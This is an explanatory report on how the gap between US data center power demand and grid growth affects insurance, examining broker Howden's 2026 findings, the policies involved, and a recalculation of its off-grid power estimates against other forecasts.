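# Why the insurance broker Howden studied data center power risk, and how that risk changes insurance

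## How data centers get their power and their insurance

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software around the clock. It needs a steady supply of electricity, and its owner needs insurance against fires, storms and breakdowns that could wreck the building or cut off the rent. In November 2026 the insurance broker Howden examined power and insurance together. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports Howden's finding that power supplied to US data centers has grown about 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown about 2% a year. How this gap affects insurers depends on how electricity reaches the computers and what each policy pays for.

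### From the grid to the servers

The industry measures a data center's size by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a rate, like the flow through a pipe; the amount used over time is measured in megawatt-hours. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a December 2024 review for the state's legislature, puts a small site at 5 to 20 MW and a large one at 100 MW or more. A Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW. The biggest campuses are much larger, and engineers at the insurer Zurich have reviewed at least two projects of 2 gigawatts (GW), according to Zurich North America's *Data center risks right now* (2026). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

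Electricity arrives over high-voltage lines at a substation, which holds the meter, switches that can disconnect the site, and large transformers that lower the voltage. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional layout in which cables then carry the power around the site at roughly 11,000 to 15,000 volts, and smaller transformers reduce the voltage to about 400. The power then usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which is made up of power electronics with batteries attached, to the server racks.

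*Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes what a site with 100 MW of computers would contain. The design repeats a 2.5 MW block 40 times, and each block has its own transformer, switchboard, backup generator and four UPS modules. The whole site has 40 generators and 160 UPS modules. Four sets of main transformers feed it; three can carry the load, and the fourth is a spare. A spare transformer alone does not make a site reliable, because reliability depends on the whole path from the grid to the rack. Challa and colleagues warn against judging redundancy from a single duplicated part.

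The site also draws more power than its computers use, mostly because of cooling. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.56 units of electricity drawn for every unit that reaches the computers, and 1.09 at Google's sites. At those ratios, a site whose computers use 100 MW needs between 109 and 156 MW from outside.

### What backup power can do

If the grid voltage moves outside the range that computers tolerate, the UPS batteries take over at once. Meier and colleagues report that the batteries typically last 1 to 2 minutes at "hyperscale" sites (the very large ones that serve companies such as Google and Microsoft), about 5 minutes at sites that rent space to many customers, and 10 to 15 minutes at sites for financial firms. That is normally enough, because backup generators start a few seconds after the supply fails, as *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains.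 Some sites that train AI models have no UPS for their computers. They save their progress at intervals and accept losing whatever they computed since the last save, because this costs them less than batteries would.

On July 22, 2026, a fault hit a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, and data centers drawing about 3,000 MW switched from the grid to their own backup power. Henry, chief engineer at Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability, describes the event in *Large Load Risk*. The sudden drop in demand made the grid's frequency jump across the eastern United States. Equipment that protects a data center can therefore disturb the grid for everyone else, and utilities now have to plan for this.

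Owners want their generators to carry a site through an outage of several days, but fuel limits how long they can run. The Uptime Institute (2026), which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Some sites store up to 96 hours' worth, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. Tanks in constant use typically need a refill every 48 hours, according to Bisnow's *Why Using Diesel Generators At Virginia Data Centers Poses 'A Real Risk'*, so sites depend on fuel deliveries during a long regional blackout.

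Most data center operators in Virginia told JLARC that they had seen no more than two minor outages per site in the previous two years, and nearly all of those lasted between one and five hours. These reports are the operators' own and cover one state over a short period, so they give little indication of how backup generators would cope with a week-long blackout.

Air pollution rules also limit the use of backup generators. Federal rules don't cap the hours an emergency engine may run in an emergency, but they allow certain engines only 50 hours a year for some other purposes, according to *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Virginia's permits also cap each site's total emissions. JLARC found that a campus running all its generators would probably reach that cap within a few days, even in an emergency.

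The textbook chapter *Diesel Generators* points out that diesel generators are cheap to buy but expensive to run, which makes them a poor choice for everyday supply. A developer whose grid connection is two years late therefore cannot simply open the data center and run it on its backup generators.

### Interconnection and behind-the-meter generation

Interconnection is the study, approval and building work needed to connect a large user or a power plant to the grid. The study covers how the new load would affect everyone else's supply. For a large campus, Challa and colleagues list the main checks: whether the system can withstand the failure of a line or transformer, whether voltage stays steady, how large a short-circuit current could flow, and what happens if the whole load disappears or returns at once. The events of July 22 show why the last check is needed.

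Construction comes next. A site below 100 MW can often connect through a single utility substation. Challa and colleagues expect larger sites to need several substations, longer transmission lines or upgrades to the surrounding network. The developer controls little of that work.

Instead of drawing power from the public grid, a data center can use behind-the-meter generation, which means producing power on its own side of the utility meter. Backup diesel generators also sit behind the meter, but the term usually refers to plants that supply a site day to day, such as gas turbines, often with batteries. Grid delays have led developers to plan their own gas plants, many of them as a stopgap until they get a grid connection, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). A data center that runs its own plant also takes on the risks of a power station.

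### Who does what in insurance

A hypothetical campus with 100 MW of power for computers can illustrate how the insurance works. Its owner leases all of it to one technology company at $150 per kilowatt per month. One hundred megawatts is 100,000 kilowatts, so the rent is $15 million a month, or about $0.5 million a day.

Zurich North America estimates that the land, building, power and cooling for a 100 MW AI site cost about $900 million to $1.5 billion, and that servers, networking gear and chips add $2.5 billion or more. If the tenant owns the computers, the landlord insures the building, the electrical equipment and the rent, while the tenant insures the computers and its own income. One fire could lead to large claims from both.

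The owner is the client, also called the insured or the policyholder. The client hires a broker, a firm that arranges insurance with insurers for commission or fees and does not carry the risk itself. The broker's work can start long before anyone signs a policy. In *Data centre insurance*, Howden offers to review a project for its investors, model storms and other natural hazards at the site, design the set of policies and negotiate with insurers. Howden cites a $1.6 billion insurance program for one hyperscale data center in the southern United States.

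The insurer collects a payment, called a premium, from the client and must pay when a covered loss happens. It usually passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. On a project this large, several insurers share the cover, often in layers. For example, one group might pay the first $200 million of a loss and another group the next $300 million. In *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty*, Wilde (2026), a lawyer writing for policyholders, considers this arrangement a practical necessity but sees a drawback for clients, because each insurer may use different wording and take a different view of the same claim.

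Insurance capacity, which is unrelated to a site's capacity in megawatts, is the most that insurers together will cover on one site or project. It is limited even when many insurers take part, partly because of accumulation, the insured value that one event could damage at the same time. Insurers are comfortable covering twenty data halls in twenty towns, but a single tornado might hit all twenty if they were on one campus.

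Every policy also says how much of a loss stays with the client:

- The limit is the most a policy will pay for one loss. A policy may also have sublimits, which are lower limits for particular kinds of loss.
- The deductible is the part of each loss that the client pays first. If repairs cost $12 million and the deductible is $1 million, the insurer pays $11 million.
- The waiting period is the time after an interruption begins for which the policy pays nothing. It does for lost income what the deductible does for repairs.

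Suppose a fire closes the example campus for 60 days and the lease lets the tenant stop paying. The owner loses $30 million in rent. A 10-day waiting period reduces the insured loss to $25 million. If the limit for lost rent is $20 million, the insurer pays $20 million and the owner bears the other $10 million.

### The policies in the order a project meets them

Builder's risk insurance comes first and covers physical damage to a project under construction. Outside the US, it is called construction all risks. Severe weather has been the leading cause of loss in Zurich's US data center builder's risk business for the past three years, partly because developers are moving inland to places with more tornadoes and hail. The next leading cause is welding and other hot work. In one 2025 loss, a welder's spark landed on an air filter after workers had installed sensitive equipment but before the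 permanent fire protection was in place.

Delay in start-up (DSU) cover usually comes with builder's risk. It pays for income lost when insured physical damage makes a project open late. If a tornado delays the opening of the illustrative campus by 90 days, the owner loses $45 million in rent. DSU cover with a 30-day waiting period would pay $30 million of that. Wilde complains that buyers often negotiate this cover as an afterthought, which looks unwise given how long replacement parts can take. Zurich cites a Turner Construction index showing waits of 65 to 85 weeks for switchgear and 45 to 100 weeks for generators.

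Once the building is finished, property insurance replaces builder's risk and pays for damage to the buildings and equipment. Business interruption (BI) insurance replaces DSU and covers income lost when insured physical damage stops an operating business. A landlord may buy it as loss-of-rent cover. BI pays for losses during a "period of restoration," roughly the time repairs should take. Wilde objects that this fits data centers badly, because customers who moved their work elsewhere during an outage may not return as soon as repairs end.

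Owners can extend business interruption (BI) cover to losses caused by damage at a utility that supplies the site, such as a fire at the utility's substation. This extension, called service interruption cover, often has a sublimit well below the main limit.

In practice, construction and operation often overlap. Zurich North America describes phased handovers as the norm, with one hall opening while builders are still working on the next. Construction and operating policies then both apply on the same campus. If a crane on the unfinished side cuts power to the working side, the two sets of insurers may disagree about which of them should cover the loss.

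Equipment breakdown insurance covers machinery that fails from an internal fault, such as a transformer that short-circuits or a generator that breaks apart. Standard property policies often exclude these failures. A site with 40 generators and 160 UPS modules has a lot of equipment that could fail this way, and Wilde advises owners to check that their cover includes everything they have installed.

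Owners and contractors carry liability insurance at every stage of a project, starting on the first day on site. It pays what they owe others for injury or property damage, such as when a fire in the electrical room spreads to the tenant's servers. It does not usually pay the penalties an owner owes for breaking a service level agreement, a contract that promises the tenant a set standard of power and cooling. Howden lists cover for those breaches as a separate product.

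Most of these policies pay only after physical damage, which matters a great deal when power is short. Suppose the illustrative campus opens a month late and loses $15 million in rent. If the delay happened because a transformer burned during testing, the owner can claim under DSU, less the waiting period. If it happened because the utility has not finished the line, there is no physical damage and the owner bears the whole loss. Non-damage business interruption (NDBI) insurance covers income lost without damage to property, but only for events that the policy names.

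## Why a broker studied the power supply

The supply of electricity now determines where developers can build many US data centers and when those sites can open. Howden advises the developers and arranges insurance for power companies. When the grid cannot supply a site in time and the developer builds a gas plant instead, both parts of Howden's business get more work. Howden therefore has a strong commercial interest in studying the power supply, which is also a reason to treat its findings with some care.

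### What Howden sells

Howden says it is one of the ten largest brokers in the world and the third-largest source of business for Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large or unusual risks. In 2025 it placed $50 billion of specialty premiums, which are for fields such as energy and construction that need expert underwriters, the people at an insurer who decide whether to take on a risk and at what price. Howden's brokers also look after 275 GW of power generation and storage around the world.

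A broker's commission is a percentage of the premium, so it rises when the client buys more insurance or pays a higher price for it. A fee is a sum the client agrees to pay for the broker's work, regardless of the premium. Howden's data center page gives no rates for either.

The page advertises policies with limits of up to $5 billion, including some for risks that arise well before construction. For example, a developer can insure against a legal challenge to its permits or problems with mineral rights under the land. During construction, it can buy builder's risk, delay in start-up (DSU) and terrorism cover. Once the site is operating, the owner can add cyber, loss-of-rent and political violence policies. When the owner sells, warranty and indemnity insurance can pay if the seller's promises about the business prove false.

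Howden also lists past projects, including a $1.5 billion insurance program for a site in the south of England and work on a $1 billion data center in Japan. Howden says its staff gained some of this experience at other employers, so the list includes work done outside Howden.

### The *Supercycle* research

Howden's September 2026 research, *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*, covered weather, war and liability. Howden compared the locations of operating US data centers with government storm records and found that 20 locations held about 80% of the floor space that severe tornadoes and hail had hit in ten years (Rosanes, 2026, *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*).

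The war research could draw on the attacks of March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also hit. Independent accounts called these the first known deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centers. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners who want that protection have to buy it separately. Howden found that liability risks, too, cluster in ways that one client's insurance program would not reveal.

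Howden also proposed a remedy, arguing that capital markets are well suited to take on some of the catastrophe risk (Willard, 2026, *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*). They do this through insurance-linked securities (ILS), such as bonds whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

The power research followed in November. According to Lisay (2026), in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*, Howden found that power constraints were adding up to 72 months to construction times and that the power shortage was creating gaps in cover. It also found that operators were turning to onsite generation, which brings new energy risks. Ten days later, Arshad reported the 19% and 2% growth rates for a general business audience and linked to Lisay's article as the source. Because the November findings have reached the public through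 press reports, Howden's data and method are harder to check than its conclusions.

### Who needs the research

In September, Stuart Adam, head of natural resources at Howden US, explained why the firm studied the power supply. He told Rosanes that "developers, investors, and insurers" need to understand the new risks long before construction starts. Each group can use research on power, though for different purposes.

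Developers need advice about power risk when they choose a site. Adam said they often pick places for power and space despite the extreme weather there. The insurer FM, whose figures Rosanes also cites, found that 64% of the US data center capacity under construction in 2026 was outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia. Once a developer has bought the land and signed an agreement with the utility, a broker can do little about the location except look for insurance that fits it. Earlier advice can change the choice of site. It also introduces the broker to the client months or years before the client buys a large policy, and that introduction is probably worth more to Howden than any fee for the advice.

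Underwriters also lack past claims to guide their pricing. A home insurer can set prices from decades of fire claims. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) explains that the newest AI campuses have little loss experience because only a few are fully operational. The data company Verisk argues in *New resource provides building-level information* that insurers may often rely on incomplete or inconsistent data even about where data centers are. Verisk was launching a database of more than 2,500 US facilities at the time, so it too had a commercial interest in the problem it described.

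Power matters especially to underwriters because power failures cause so many interruptions. Swiss Re cites an Uptime Institute survey that attributes 45% of data center outages to power supply. Recamara (2026) reports in *Power insurers are pricing grid risk on yesterday's data* that insurers are not yet charging for the strain that data centers and heat waves put on US grids. Lockton, another broker, reports that insurers do now examine whether a site has two separate grid connections, what alternative fuels it can use and whether it generates its own electricity. A broker with good answers to these questions can persuade more insurers to offer cover. Howden makes the same case for its own modeling of natural hazards, arguing that insurers' standard models can miss the design features of a particular project.

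Lenders care more about being repaid than about the grid itself, and they ask for proof of insurance before they release money. Swiss Re notes that lenders demand limits equal to the full cost of construction, even when the maximum probable loss (the most that one realistic event would destroy) is much lower. If a campus costs $1 billion to build and engineers think the worst realistic fire would destroy $300 million of it, the lender may still require a $1 billion limit. Howden sells early advice partly as a way to meet such requirements and "boost bankability," which means making a project acceptable to lenders.

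Full cover for physical damage still leaves a lender exposed if the utility delivers power late. The insurance broker Marsh says investors may worry about whether new data centers can get reliable power at all. Lenders can use research on power delays to see which losses the insurance certificate leaves out. The research can also create demand for additional products such as non-damage business interruption (NDBI) insurance.

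### How much premium is at stake

S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, published in April 2026, estimates that data centers could generate $10 billion in new premiums in 2026. By comparison, insurers collect about $5 billion a year from global aviation. Swiss Re forecasts that data center premiums will reach $24.2 billion a year by 2030, up from $10.6 billion.

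The data center insurance market attracts Howden mostly for its growth. The whole $10 billion market would equal a fifth of the specialty premiums that Howden placed in 2025. If brokers earned an average commission of 10% (a round number for illustration), the growth that Swiss Re describes would raise their combined annual income from data centers from about $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion.

Other forecasts are similar. Allianz Commercial's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026) puts the market at $24 billion by 2030, and Verisk gives about $10 billion in 2026 and $23 billion in 2030. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the forecasts could come from one broker's estimate. Swiss Re credits its figures to the broker Aon, by way of an investment firm's newsletter, and Verisk credits unnamed "industry sources".

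The forecasts also count different things. S&P Global Ratings writes of "new" premiums, a word Insurance Times (2026) repeats. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Offer a Potential $10 Billion Windfall for Insurers* (2026) treats the same $10 billion as the size of the whole market. The whole-market reading fits better with the comparison to aviation, where the $5 billion is a total. Swiss Re does not give a year for its $10.6 billion. Rosanes (2026), in *Aon expands data center insurance program to $5bn amid capacity crunch*, writes that premiums will "nearly double" by 2030. That is a smaller rise than Swiss Re's, which a later starting year could explain.

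Estimates of the investment behind the premiums vary even more. S&P Global Ratings expects annual data center investment to pass $300 billion by 2027. Swiss Re estimates that five large technology companies alone will spend about $450 billion on physical AI infrastructure in 2026, including servers and chips. Howden's *The future of data centres and what it means for construction insurance* forecasts more than $1 trillion a year "within the coming years." A forecaster who starts from a larger total, or assumes that owners will insure their computers as well as their buildings, will predict more premium.

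However, owners may not buy all that insurance. S&P Global Ratings expects the largest technology companies to keep much of their risk in captives, which are insurers that companies own to cover their own risks. A captive may buy reinsurance, but outside insurers earn no premium and brokers earn no commission on the risk it keeps.

In September 2026, *AI data centers have a hidden cost few highlighted* (Cawley, 2026) put the "insurance price tag" much higher, at $200 billion. That is more than eight times Swiss Re's forecast for 2030, so it cannot be a yearly figure on the same basis as the others, but it could be a total over many years. If premiums grew steadily from $10.6 billion in 2026 to $24.2 billion in 2030, insurers would collect about $84 billion over those five years and would need several more years to reach $200 billion.

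Cawley's figure could also describe insurance capacity instead of premiums. Reinsurance News reports a Swiss Re estimate of up to $90 billion in total premiums until 2030, close to the $84 billion above. Swiss Re also estimates that supporting this insurance would require $200 billion to $400 billion in capital, which is money insurers must have available for claims, not what clients pay for cover. The lower end matches Cawley's figure, although that may be a coincidence.

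### Rivals and their research

Howden is one of several brokers publishing on data center power. Marsh has written about the choice between the grid and onsite plants, and warns that a site with no grid connection has no grid to fall back on if a generator fails. That is a serious problem for owners who promise 99.999% uptime, which allows only about five minutes of downtime a year. WTW (2025), the parent of the broker Willis, discusses small nuclear reactors for data centers and notes that regulators set the amount of insurance a nuclear project must buy, whatever its size.

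The quality of this material varies. Gallagher quotes a speaker who cites unnamed "experts" for the claim that a ChatGPT search takes ten times as much energy as a Google search. An insurer could not price a policy with that claim. Aon, itself a broker specializing in data centers, says in *Securing Power* that working with such a broker is "essential," and makes this one of the paper's three key takeaways.

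Brokers have reason to advertise now because their role is growing. No single insurer can cover a site worth $20 billion or more, so S&P Global Ratings expects the market to rely more on shared programs that an insurer or broker puts together. Data Centre Magazine reports that Aon, Willis and the insurer AIG launched or expanded such programs in 2026. Developers will see similar promises from each broker, and a widely quoted study can help one firm stand out.

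### How far to trust a broker's findings

A broker paid by commission earns more when its clients buy more cover, and research that reveals uninsured risks encourages them to buy it. If a client pays a $20 million premium and the commission is 10%, the broker earns $2 million. If better analysis showed that the client could safely buy less cover for $15 million, the broker would lose $500,000 by telling the client. A fixed fee removes that loss, but the broker still benefits if the client comes to see its problems as complicated.

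In July 2026 the broker Willis warned that many firms may be securing insurance capacity "beyond their actual exposure," according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). This counts against the idea that broker research always exaggerates the need for insurance. But the warning could also bring brokers business, since a client worried about over-insurance may hire one to measure its risks.

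Brokers are worth listening to mainly because they see parts of the market that others cannot. According to Swiss Re, insurers may receive separate programs for a building, its equipment and its power plant, and not notice that one explosion could trigger claims on all three. A broker that arranged those programs would know this, as well as which insurers had declined the risk and what wording the others had insisted on. At Howden, Adam has led insurance strategy for NextEra Energy and Dominion Energy, two large US power companies, and so knows the grid's problems from the utilities' side. Hamish Ravindran, who handles large clients in Asia, previously underwrote property risks at FM and worked as an engineer for Malaysia's power utility.

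Howden's published findings draw only partly on its knowledge of claims and negotiations, which stays largely private, as its clients would expect. The September weather work used government storm records and revenue data from 451 Research, a technology research firm, so anyone with access to those sources could repeat it. This makes the research easier to verify, but it gives outsiders less of what makes a broker's view distinctive.

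Bias is most likely to enter in how the figures are presented. Rosanes reports that data centers in the 20 storm-prone locations earn about $16 billion a year and compares this with the size of the global cyber insurance market. The comparison doesn't show how much insurance those sites need, because it sets data center sales against insurers' premiums, though the numbers may be close. Howden's November estimate that data centers might have to find up to 58% of their power off the grid also needs care, because Howden considers that outcome unlikely and people who read only a headline can easily miss this.

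Howden is a better authority on what insurers exclude and what they ask about a site's power than on how fast electricity demand will grow. It negotiates over exclusions every day, but it uses much the same electricity statistics as everyone else.

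## Testing Howden's numbers on power demand and the grid

Arshad also reports that data centers took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. Howden estimates that to keep to that share through 2030 at current growth rates, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 GW, from off-grid sources. It considers that outcome unlikely. Because the 58% figure assumes that data centers' share of grid capacity won't grow, it is a poor guide to how many private power plants insurers should expect.

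### What "ten times faster" means

Dividing 19 by 2 gives 9.5, which explains the "tenfold" in Lisay's headline. The ratio compares two growth rates, not the amounts of power needed and available. Some coverage missed this. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* said that demand "currently outstrips supply by ten times," which would mean that nine in ten data centers had no electricity.

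The growth rates alone, 19% a year for data center demand and 2% for grid capacity, don't show that the US is running out of power, because data centers start from a much smaller base. If the grid's capacity in 2025 is 100 units and data centers use 5, then in the first year data centers need 0.95 units more, while the grid adds 2. At these rates, the annual increase in data center demand would not exceed the capacity added to the grid until 2031. Shortages can start much earlier, because other customers also want the new capacity and much of it is far from the sites developers have chosen.

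Utilities can also probably expand the grid faster than the 2% figure suggests. The grid grew slowly partly because nobody needed it to grow faster. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that US power demand barely grew for about 25 years and that utilities "got out of practice" at building. They may need years to relearn how.

### Where the 58% comes from

A short calculation reproduces Howden's figure, though Howden may have reached it another way. Demand that grows 19% a year for five years multiplies by 1.19⁵, or 2.39. If the grid supplies only as much in 2030 as it did in 2025, it covers 1 ÷ 2.39, or 42%, of 2030 demand. The other 58% has to come from other sources.

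That calculation holds the grid's supply to data centers at its 2025 level, but Howden's premise is that data centers get a constant 5% of a growing grid, so their supply should grow too. If it grows 2% a year, it will be 1.10 times as large after five years and cover 46% of demand, and the share from off the grid falls to 54%. Howden's "up to" may allow for this.

The gigawatt figures are harder to reproduce. If 110 GW is 58% of the total, data centers would need about 190 GW in 2030, which at 19% growth a year implies about 80 GW in 2025. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) has the best-known count, which is much lower at 64.4 GW for 2025. It uses data from 451 Research, whose revenue figures Howden used in its September storm work. The 64.4 GW does fit the 5% share, since US power plants have a combined capacity of roughly 1,300 GW. But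 growing it at 19% a year gives only 154 GW in 2030, and 58% of that is 89 GW.

Howden may have started from a larger base, or it may have applied its percentage to somebody else's total for 2030. 451 Research forecasts 183.2 GW for that year, and 58% of that is 106 GW, which could be rounded to "roughly 110."

The assumption about the grid share matters much more than any of this rounding. No law or engineering rule holds data centers to 5% of the grid, and their share has been rising for years. If the grid supplies all their power, Howden's growth rates take data centers from 5 units out of 100 in 2025 to 11.9 out of 110.4 in 2030, or about 11%. The same two growth rates can produce an off-grid share of either 58% or zero, depending on how much of the grid's power data centers can get.

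### Capacity, peak demand and yearly consumption

Checking the 19% requires first deciding what it measures, because Arshad refers to "power to data centers" in one sentence and "power use" in the next, and these can be quite different quantities.

In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from the government-funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) distinguish several measures of data center power. A site's power capacity is the most electricity it can supply to its computers. Its grid interconnection capacity is the most power requested from the utility, which also covers cooling, other systems and a margin. Peak demand is what the site draws in its busiest hour. Yearly consumption is the total used in twelve months, and national totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.

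The example campus has 100 MW for its computers. Its owner might ask the utility for 140 MW, reach a peak of 100 MW and average 70 MW over the year, or about 0.6 TWh in total. A newspaper could fairly call it a 140 MW, a 100 MW or a 70 MW data center. The utility has to build for the peak, or for the amount it has promised, while yearly consumption determines how much fuel power stations burn.

The gap between capacity and consumption depends heavily on how intensively servers are used. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 servers training AI models will run at 80% of their computing capability, and servers answering users' requests at 20%. When they raise the figure for servers answering requests to 30%, and also raise the power those servers draw while idle from 20% to 30% of their maximum, their estimate of national consumption in 2030 rises by a fifth without any additional data centers.

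The national totals differ in the same way. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of about 22 GW. 451 Research's figures imply about 51 GW of grid power for that year. 451 Research includes cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues leave out, but much of the gap probably comes from comparing average use with a figure closer to capacity.

### Has demand really grown 19% a year?

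Growth of 19% a year for 25 years multiplies a quantity by 77. If data centers' electricity consumption had grown that fast to reach 192 TWh in 2024, it would have been about 3 TWh in 2000. That seems far too low, because it equals an average of 340 MW for all the country's data centers combined at the height of the dot-com boom, less than one large campus can draw today.

More recent records also show slower growth in consumption. Berkeley Lab said in December 2024 that data center load had tripled over the past decade, or grown by nearly 12% a year. At 19% a year, it would have grown almost sixfold. Growth has sped up since 2018. Data centers' share of US electricity use rose from 1.9% that year to 4.7% in 2024, and since total US demand hardly rose in that period, their consumption must have grown by about 17% a year.

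Comparing estimates from different editions can mislead. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives 176 TWh for 2023, but that figure comes from the laboratory's older study. Smith and colleagues have since revised the earlier years slightly downward, so the increase to 192 TWh in 2024 was larger than the 9% calculated from 176 TWh.

Capacity has grown faster. According to S&P Global, grid power supplied to data centers rose 25% in 2025 and has nearly tripled since 2020, which is close to 24% a year. This series covers hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining sites. In 2000 crypto mining did not exist, there were very few hyperscale sites, and most companies kept their servers in their own buildings. A count that starts from almost nothing can easily grow 77-fold, partly because it adds computing that has moved out of those buildings.

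If Howden used a series of this kind, its 19% growth rate could be right for large commercial data centers, the ones that buy large insurance programs. But it is almost certainly too high for all US data center electricity use since 2000.

### What forecasters expect by 2030

The 19% forecast could still be reasonable even though the history is exaggerated. In *Powering Intelligence 2026*, Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) at EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, expect data centers to use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. They base their estimate on lists of data centers that are operating, under construction or planned. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the range as 380 to 790 TWh.

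Smith and colleagues start from shipments of servers and chips instead. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The two studies look closer in percentages than in TWh because they divide by different totals. Smith and colleagues use a forecast of about 5,500 TWh for total US consumption in 2030. EPRI's high case implies roughly 4,650 TWh, and 649 TWh would be 14% of that.

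The table shows each forecast as a yearly growth rate and the result of the reconstructed calculation at that rate, assuming the grid's supply to data centers rises 2% a year.

| Basis for the growth rate | Growth per year | Share needed from off the grid in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, consumption over the past decade | 12% | 36% |
| EPRI, low case | 12% | 37% |
| S&P Global, forecast of June 2025 | 15% | 45% |
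| Howden | 19% | 54% |
| Smith and colleagues, central estimate | 23% | 60% |
| S&P Global, forecast of April 2026 | 23% | 61% |
| EPRI, high case | 27% | 66% |

Howden's 19% rate falls in the middle of the forecasts, and two of the more detailed ones are higher. The rate is therefore a weaker reason to doubt the 58% than other parts of the calculation.

The implied total of 190 GW also has some support, since it is close to 451 Research's 183.2 GW. Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW, which would need about 170 GW of capacity if the ratio of capacity to average use stays where it was in 2024. Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) reports a much lower estimate from the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, that US data center capacity may reach 110 GW by 2030. Howden's scenario needs that much from off-grid power alone. The International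 Energy Agency's forecast, which isn't specific to the US, is also lower. Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports it as a doubling, which would be growth of about 15% a year from 2025.

Forecasts of data center power demand have changed so much that they deserve wide margins. In June 2025, 451 Research expected demand of 117.1 GW in 2030. A few months later, S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025* (2025) gave 134.4 GW, and by April 2026 the forecast was 183.2 GW, 56% higher than in June. The June forecast for the end of 2025 was also too low, at 58 GW compared with an actual 64.4 GW. EPRI's range for 2030 is about 60% higher than the one it published in 2024.

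### Announced projects that may never open

Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) assessed announced data centers project by project and concluded that over half of their power demand is unlikely to materialize by 2035. Rystad attributes the shortfall to queues for grid connections, long waits for equipment, and permitting.

Some of the requests were speculative. A developer may ask several utilities for power and build only where it gets the first good offer, so one data center appears in several forecasts. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini (2026), two thirds of electricity executives believed that about a fifth of data center load requests never materialize. This is an opinion about requests, and it is much less pessimistic than Rystad's count of announcements. In the same survey, 77% of executives said speculative requests make it hard to forecast demand, and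 60% worried about stranded assets, meaning equipment that customers end up not needing.

How much this lowers the forecasts depends on whether they had already allowed for it, as EPRI's had. EPRI's low case includes most of the projects now under construction and only a quarter of those in advanced planning. Even its high case leaves out 70% of the projects in early planning. EPRI also warns against treating announced megawatts as a forecast of peak demand, because new sites take several years to fill up and usually peak well below their stated maximum. Utilities' forecasts may need to be lowered more. Energy Central's *U.S. Peak Load Growth to Soar Principally Due to Data Centers* compares about 90 GW of forecast growth from data centers with industry estimates of 60 to 65 GW, and notes that even the lower figure would be the steepest growth in decades.

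Chris Taylor, chief executive of the battery developer GridStor, takes a similar view of 451 Research's forecast. He told S&P Global, "I'll take the under on the estimate," but called even the lowest estimates "shockingly large." GridStor hopes to sell batteries to data centers, so Taylor has little reason to understate demand.

Cancelled projects are also weak evidence against a power shortage, since a shortage can cause cancellations. If a developer gives up after four years in a connection queue, national demand in 2030 will be lower and Howden's 19% will look too high, even though the grid was too slow for that developer. Smith and colleagues avoid part of this problem by not modeling limits on grid power, so their 649 TWh is closer to what the industry would use if it could connect everything it plans to buy.

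### If 19% is too high

Even if data center demand grows only 12% a year, as in EPRI's low case, it rises by about 76% in five years, while a grid growing at 2% a year expands by 10%. If the grid supplied all that demand, data centers would go from using 5% of its capacity to about 8%. Howden's broad claim that demand is growing faster than the grid therefore doesn't depend on the 19% figure.

The amount of power needed from off the grid is much more sensitive to the assumptions. Starting from the implied 80 GW in 2025, growth of 12% leaves a gap of about 53 GW in 2030, roughly half of Howden's 110 GW. That still assumes data centers stay at 5% of grid capacity, which few forecasters expect. S&P Global (2026) expects behind-the-meter generation, mostly gas, to meet about 25% of new data center demand by 2030. In Howden's scenario, such generation would have to meet all of the new demand.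 A quarter of 110 GW is about 28 GW, or 15% of the implied total. That would still be a large market for an underwriter who insures gas turbines, but a quarter of the size the headline figure suggests.

The grid can also deliver more electricity without adding capacity if existing plants generate more. A 1,000 MW gas plant that averages half its full output makes 4.4 TWh a year, and at 70% it makes 6.1 TWh. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) models faster data center growth than in its baseline. In that scenario, existing gas and coal plants meet 55% to 85% of the extra demand through 2030 by generating more, because developers cannot add much new capacity in so short a time. This weakens any argument that consumption can grow only as fast as capacity. Using existing plants more helps little on the hottest afternoon of the year, when they are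 already running, or at a site whose local power line is full.

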